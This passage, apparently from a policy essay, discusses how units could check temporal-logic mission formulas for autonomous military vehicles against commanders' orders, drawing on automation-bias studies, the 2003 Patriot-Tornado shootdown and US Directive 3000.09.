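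The lieutenant can also object that the convoy's trucks often break down beyond the last house, so "left the village" is a poor test. The software's closest equivalent is a failed conflict or realisability check, which covers only orders that the vehicle can't guarantee to carry out under its rules and assumptions. The staff could ask a language model for a likely purpose or a list of possible problems. The list might give them ideas for scenarios, but a plausible purpose would be a guess, and a commander in a hurry might accept it for the same reason people accept fluent restatements.

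A person therefore has to give the confirmation brief on the vehicle's behalf. The operator can explain the mission's purpose to the commander in their own words and name one case the formula doesn't handle. As in rehearsals, the unit can invite people whose own missions are affected to the previews. The convoy's commander would know more than the operator about where the trucks are likely to stop.

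### When there are hours to plan

No armed force has published a procedure for validating mission formulas. The one proposed here combines the checks according to the evidence for each.

| | Hours to plan | Minutes to plan | Change during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The order and its purpose | An approved template, if one fits | The current formula and the trace so far |
| Checks | Scenarios, automatic checks, restatement, distinguishing questions, several previews | Automatic checks, a few lines on what the formula permits, up to three questions, one preview | Automatic checks from the vehicle's present state, and a comparison of the old and new formulas |
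| Who answers | The commander | An operator who knows the purpose, or the commander by radio | Whoever has authority to change the order |
| What to record | All scenarios, answers, edits and previews | The template, its entries, the answers and the checks skipped | The old and new formulas, who approved the change, and the vehicle's acknowledgement |
| When to fall back | The commander's answers conflict and nobody can resolve them | A question has no answer when time runs out | The link fails, or no acceptable continuation exists |

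Army doctrine advises commanders to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinates. If an order arrives at 06:00 for a launch at noon, the commander should issue instructions by 08:00. A human unit would need the other four hours to plan and prepare. Software can plan a single vehicle's route far faster, which leaves most of that time for validation:

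1. The staff write scenarios based on the purpose of the order, and the commander confirms the verdicts. Nobody translates the order until this is done.
2. The operator writes down what sets each proposition. The convoy's commander checks the definition of c, the convoy's departure.
3. Software translates the order, runs the automatic checks and restates the formula, including what it permits.
4. The commander answers the distinguishing questions. After the automatic checks, the harbour order needs at most three.
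5. The staff test the formula against their scenarios. They watch previews from the base and from a point nearer the airfield, with the convoy leaving in some and staying in others.
6. The operator makes any corrections one at a time, comparing the formulas before and after each edit, and then briefs the commander.

The commander should answer the questions in person where possible, because a staff officer may share the operator's misunderstanding. The record should name who gave each answer. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors when using an automated aid.

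### When there are minutes to plan

Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials* reports that operators using Overland AI's software planned two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle, in under three minutes. A unit that plans this quickly would soon abandon a validation procedure that takes an hour.

Most of the validation can happen beforehand. A mission template is a formula with blanks for places and events, which a unit has already put through the full procedure. The harbour order could use this one:

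F Y ∧ (¬Y U X) ∧ (¬Z W E),

or "search X, then Y, and keep out of Z unless E has happened". The operator fills in the harbour, the airfield, the village and the convoy's departure. Nobody has to decide again what "then" and "until" mean, so the remaining errors are mostly wrong entries and badly defined propositions.

A template is safe only if the facts the unit assumed when it validated the formula still hold. Suppose the next mission is to search a port and then a warehouse inside the port. The vehicle can satisfy both search clauses by driving straight into the warehouse, because X and Y become true at the same step. This couldn't happen in the harbour mission because the two places were separate. Software should store the assumed facts with the template and reject any entry that violates one.

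If no template fits, the unit still has time for the automatic checks and a few distinguishing questions. It should ask first about the sequence of places and about events that may never happen. One preview from an unfamiliar starting point is more useful than several from the base. The unit can skip reading the raw formula. The operator can use a suspicion score to decide when to stop, but only if the unit has calibrated it on similar orders.

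The questions need a time limit, because software such as ARTEMIS can occasionally take far too long to generate its test traces. If a question arrives too late or the operator doesn't know the answer, the unit should radio the commander rather than guess, because a guess would leave a record that looks like validation. If the commander can't be reached, the unit should fall back on a template that achieves part of the mission, such as observing the harbour without going on to the airfield. Alternatively, it could drive the vehicle by remote control or delay the launch.

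The record can consist of just the order as spoken, the formula, the definitions of its propositions, the questions and answers, and a list of the checks the unit skipped. Anyone who wants to reuse the formula later needs that list. According to AI Spectrum India, the Orchestrator contest's goals include logged, auditable commands. A log of commands alone would show what the vehicle received but not which questions the commander answered.

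### When the mission changes after launch

A plan can change without the formula changing. If a road is blocked and the vehicle finds another route, the model checker can automatically test that route against the same formula. The operator needs a warning only if the new route differs in an important way from those people have approved, for instance by reaching the airfield before the harbour.

Chen and colleagues' swarm system works on this principle, keeping the mission formula fixed while plans adapt to events. In an 11-minute simulation, it took an average of 30 seconds to react to each new task. Generating the steps of a task took 18 of those seconds, including the operator's part. The simulation included 140 interface operations, or one every 4.7 seconds, although the paper describes the operator's involvement as sparse. Most of these operations concerned what the robots had seen. An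 operator working at that rate has no time to validate a new formula as well.

When the order changes, the software must account for what the vehicle has already done. Suppose the vehicle has searched the harbour and is driving to the airfield, so the trace so far is ∅, {h}, ∅. The commander radios, "Check the fuel depot before the airfield." With d for the depot, the new clause is ¬a U d. If the software applies the whole new formula from the present step, ¬a U h starts again and the vehicle turns back to the harbour. If it applies the formula to the complete trace, the harbour clause is already satisfied and the vehicle goes to the depot.

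Using the complete trace can cause the opposite problem. If the vehicle has already been to the airfield when the operator notices that ¬a U h is missing, adding the clause makes the formula false whatever the vehicle does next. The automatic checks should therefore test whether the trace so far has an acceptable continuation. If it has none, the operator has to state what the vehicle should do from that point.

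Comparing the old formula φ with the new formula φ′ then determines how much approval the change needs. The depot clause can't allow anything that φ forbade, but it may strand the vehicle if the depot is closed, so a realisability check and one confirmation should be enough. "Forget the harbour, go straight to the airfield" removes a restriction, so someone with authority over the order should see a trace that φ′ allows and φ forbade before the change takes effect.

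If the radio link is lost, an operator who has sent φ′ may believe the vehicle is following it even though the message never arrived. The contest's guidance, as quoted by Breaking Defense, requires the software to work with intermittent communications and prevent "false assumptions of control". The display should show the last formula the vehicle acknowledged and the time of that acknowledgment.

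The unit also has to choose the vehicle's fallback before launch. Stopping may leave it parked in view of the village, and the shortest way home may run through the village while the convoy is still there. A "return to base" template therefore needs the village rule too.

### Adding checks, delay and approval by habit

A unit with a weak check can add a second, but how much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose 15% of formulas are wrong, one check misses half of those, and the other misses a fifth. These figures are not measurements of mission software.

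Of 1,000 formulas, 150 are wrong, and the weaker check misses 75 of them. If the two checks' misses are independent, the stronger check misses a fifth of those 75, so 15 wrong formulas get through, or 1.5% of all the formulas. If the weaker check also misses everything the stronger one misses, 30 get through (a fifth of the 150), or 3%. The weaker check then adds nothing, because the stronger one alone would let through the same 30.

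Reading the faulty harbour formula and previewing it from the base can both miss the same error, because each can leave the operator thinking only of a mission that visits the harbour first. A question about a mission that visits the airfield first doesn't depend on the operator's imagination or the starting point, so adding it to either check helps more than adding the other check.

Checks also reject correct formulas. The Python programmers who judged assertions rejected 26% of the correct ones. At that rate, the weaker check in the example would stop 221 of the 850 correct formulas while catching 75 wrong ones. Each of those 221 rejections takes time, and after enough of them an operator may start to approve everything.

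Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice when dependable instruments contradicted it. Medical software can have a similar effect. In a 2012 review called *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

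A second person may not help much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), also led by Skitka, found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow wrong directions from it. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions but no less likely to miss events. A missing clause resembles a missed event, since nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

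Experience with AI doesn't steadily reduce overreliance on it either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off with more knowledge. None of these experiments involved approving a mission formula, so we can't use them to estimate the miss rate in the calculation above.

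During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also cited other causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. More time might have allowed the Patriot crew to question the classification, but narrower criteria could have prevented the false alarm.

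Adding checks can delay a launch, and delay can defeat a mission too. If the vehicle reaches the harbour an hour late, the people it is looking for may have gone. A slower check is also not necessarily better, as the path-drawing experiment at Lincoln Laboratory suggests. A unit should add a check before launch only if it finds faults that the other checks miss, and should do slow checks earlier, when preparing templates. The unit can accept more risk for an unarmed vehicle on open ground than for one that could enter a village beside a convoy.

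Units could directly measure how often operators approve formulas out of habit. Airport security software shows screeners fake images of weapons among the real bags and records how many they miss. During exercises, a mission tool could plant formulas with known faults and count how many the operator approves, provided it blocks any launch based on one. Showing the result of the automatic check only after the operator has answered should also help, because seeing a pass first gives the operator a reason to stop looking.

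### Directive 3000.09 and formulas written before launch

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version was still in force in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that the policy is about human judgment, which isn't the same as direct human control.

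The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic trials. The weapon must work as expected against adversaries who adapt. It must also complete engagements within limits of time and place that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input. If developers later change the system, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work.

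The directive also requires that the controls of these weapons be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and doctrine must help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

None of this explicitly requires anyone to validate a formula written minutes before launch. The testing rules cover the weapon system, and a mission specification is more naturally an input to that system than a change to it. Developers could satisfy those rules by testing a translator on thousands of orders, and it could still drop a clause from the next one. The requirement to match the commander's intentions comes closest, since a wrong formula can cause the weapon to violate it, but the directive doesn't assign anyone to compare each formula with the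 order. It does require people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander could reasonably take that to include checking the specification.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a vehicle that only searches a harbour and an airfield, even if a wrong route exposes the convoy.

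A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June 2026 goes further in some respects. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would judge whether systems work as anticipated, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. These provisions also concern systems rather than individual orders. The bill would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Wrong formulas caught before launch could be included if units report them.
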